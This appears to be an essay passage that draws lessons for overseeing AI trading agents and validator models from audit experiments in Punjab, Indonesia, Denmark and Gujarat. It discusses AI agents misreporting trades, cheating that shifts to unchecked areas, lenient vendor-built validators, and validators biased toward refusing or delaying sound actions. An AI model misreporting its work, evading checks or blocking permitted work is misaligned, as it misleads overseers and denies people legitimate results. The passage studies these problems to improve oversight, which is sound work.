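An approver can cause delays without being corrupt. Suppose a good purchase is worth 1 to the government, a bad one costs it 10, and 1 purchase in 100 is bad. Approving everything gains the government 0.89 per purchase on average. Now suppose the approver loses 10 in blame for each bad purchase and gets no credit for good ones. The approver then loses 0.1 per approval on average and nothing by delaying, so delay is the safer choice. A credit of slightly more than 0.1 for each good purchase would reverse that.

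Bańka and Chudziak's risk manager also rejects sound trades, but because of a fixed rule, whereas in Punjab the approver's incentives probably contributed to the delays.

VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article on the experiment, concludes that checks before a purchase probably do more harm than good in many places. It recommends greater autonomy with rigorous audits afterwards. That advice fits purchases where a mistake wastes a limited sum, but it fits less well where one bad action could be ruinous, because a later audit would come too late to prevent the damage.

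### Where the comparison with AI agents holds

The people in these experiments had something lasting to lose, such as a village head's office or an auditor's licence. A language model may have no comparable stake, so the reduction of 8 or 9 points in Indonesia is no guide to how much an audit that is certain to happen would deter a trading agent.

In Gujarat, though, the parties that responded to the reform were businesses. A company that builds or runs an AI agent can lose money, customers and permits, just as a textile plant can. Results on how organisations respond to being checked should therefore apply better to these companies than to their models.

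People also learn from what happens to others, which is why Olken's experiment gave neighbouring villages the same treatment. One copy of a language model doesn't learn from a penalty given to another copy unless the developer passes the result on through training, instructions or shared memory.

Copying makes audits more informative. One village's honesty is weak evidence about the next village, but a thousand copies of a model under the same instructions will behave in much the same way. If 300 randomly chosen proposals from these copies all pass accurate audits, the misreport rate for proposals of that kind is probably below 1 percent. But a missed fault is also more dangerous because every copy has it, whereas hundreds of village teams would be unlikely to discover the same trick on the same day. The estimate also no longer applies once the developer updates the model.

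A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If it misreports a particular trade in 5 percent of runs, a single run will usually show no misreport, and a developer needs 59 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. A developer can easily repeat a test that many times, unlike a researcher studying how one village builds a road.

#### What survives

The Danish result applies best to AI agents, because checking a claim against an outside record works even if the proposer doesn't fear any consequences. The check can expose a false figure whether a person or a program supplied it, as long as the proposer doesn't control the record.

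The case for independent auditors also applies to AI agents, though mainly to the companies that sell them. An agent does not pay the validator model that checks it. But the company that sells the agent may also build the validator, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Lindy do, and if its customers dislike interruptions, it has a reason to make the validator lenient. An outside body could recheck a random share of the validator's decisions, as the engineers in Gujarat rechecked one reading in five. The company should not be able to choose that body or tie its fee to the findings.

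The weaknesses of the Indonesian audits carry over to AI agents better than the size of their effect does. Vague findings are hard to penalise whether the audit covers a person or an AI agent. Cheating can also move to unchecked areas without the agent fearing audits or planning around them, because training that penalises false claims about risk but never checks intent can reinforce false claims about intent.

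The lesson from Punjab applies most directly to the people a validator calls in for difficult cases, since they may be blamed for a bad approval and get no credit for a good one. A software validator usually answers within seconds and has no reason to wait for the end of the financial year. It can still acquire the same bias if its developer penalises it in training for missing bad actions but not for refusing or delaying good ones.
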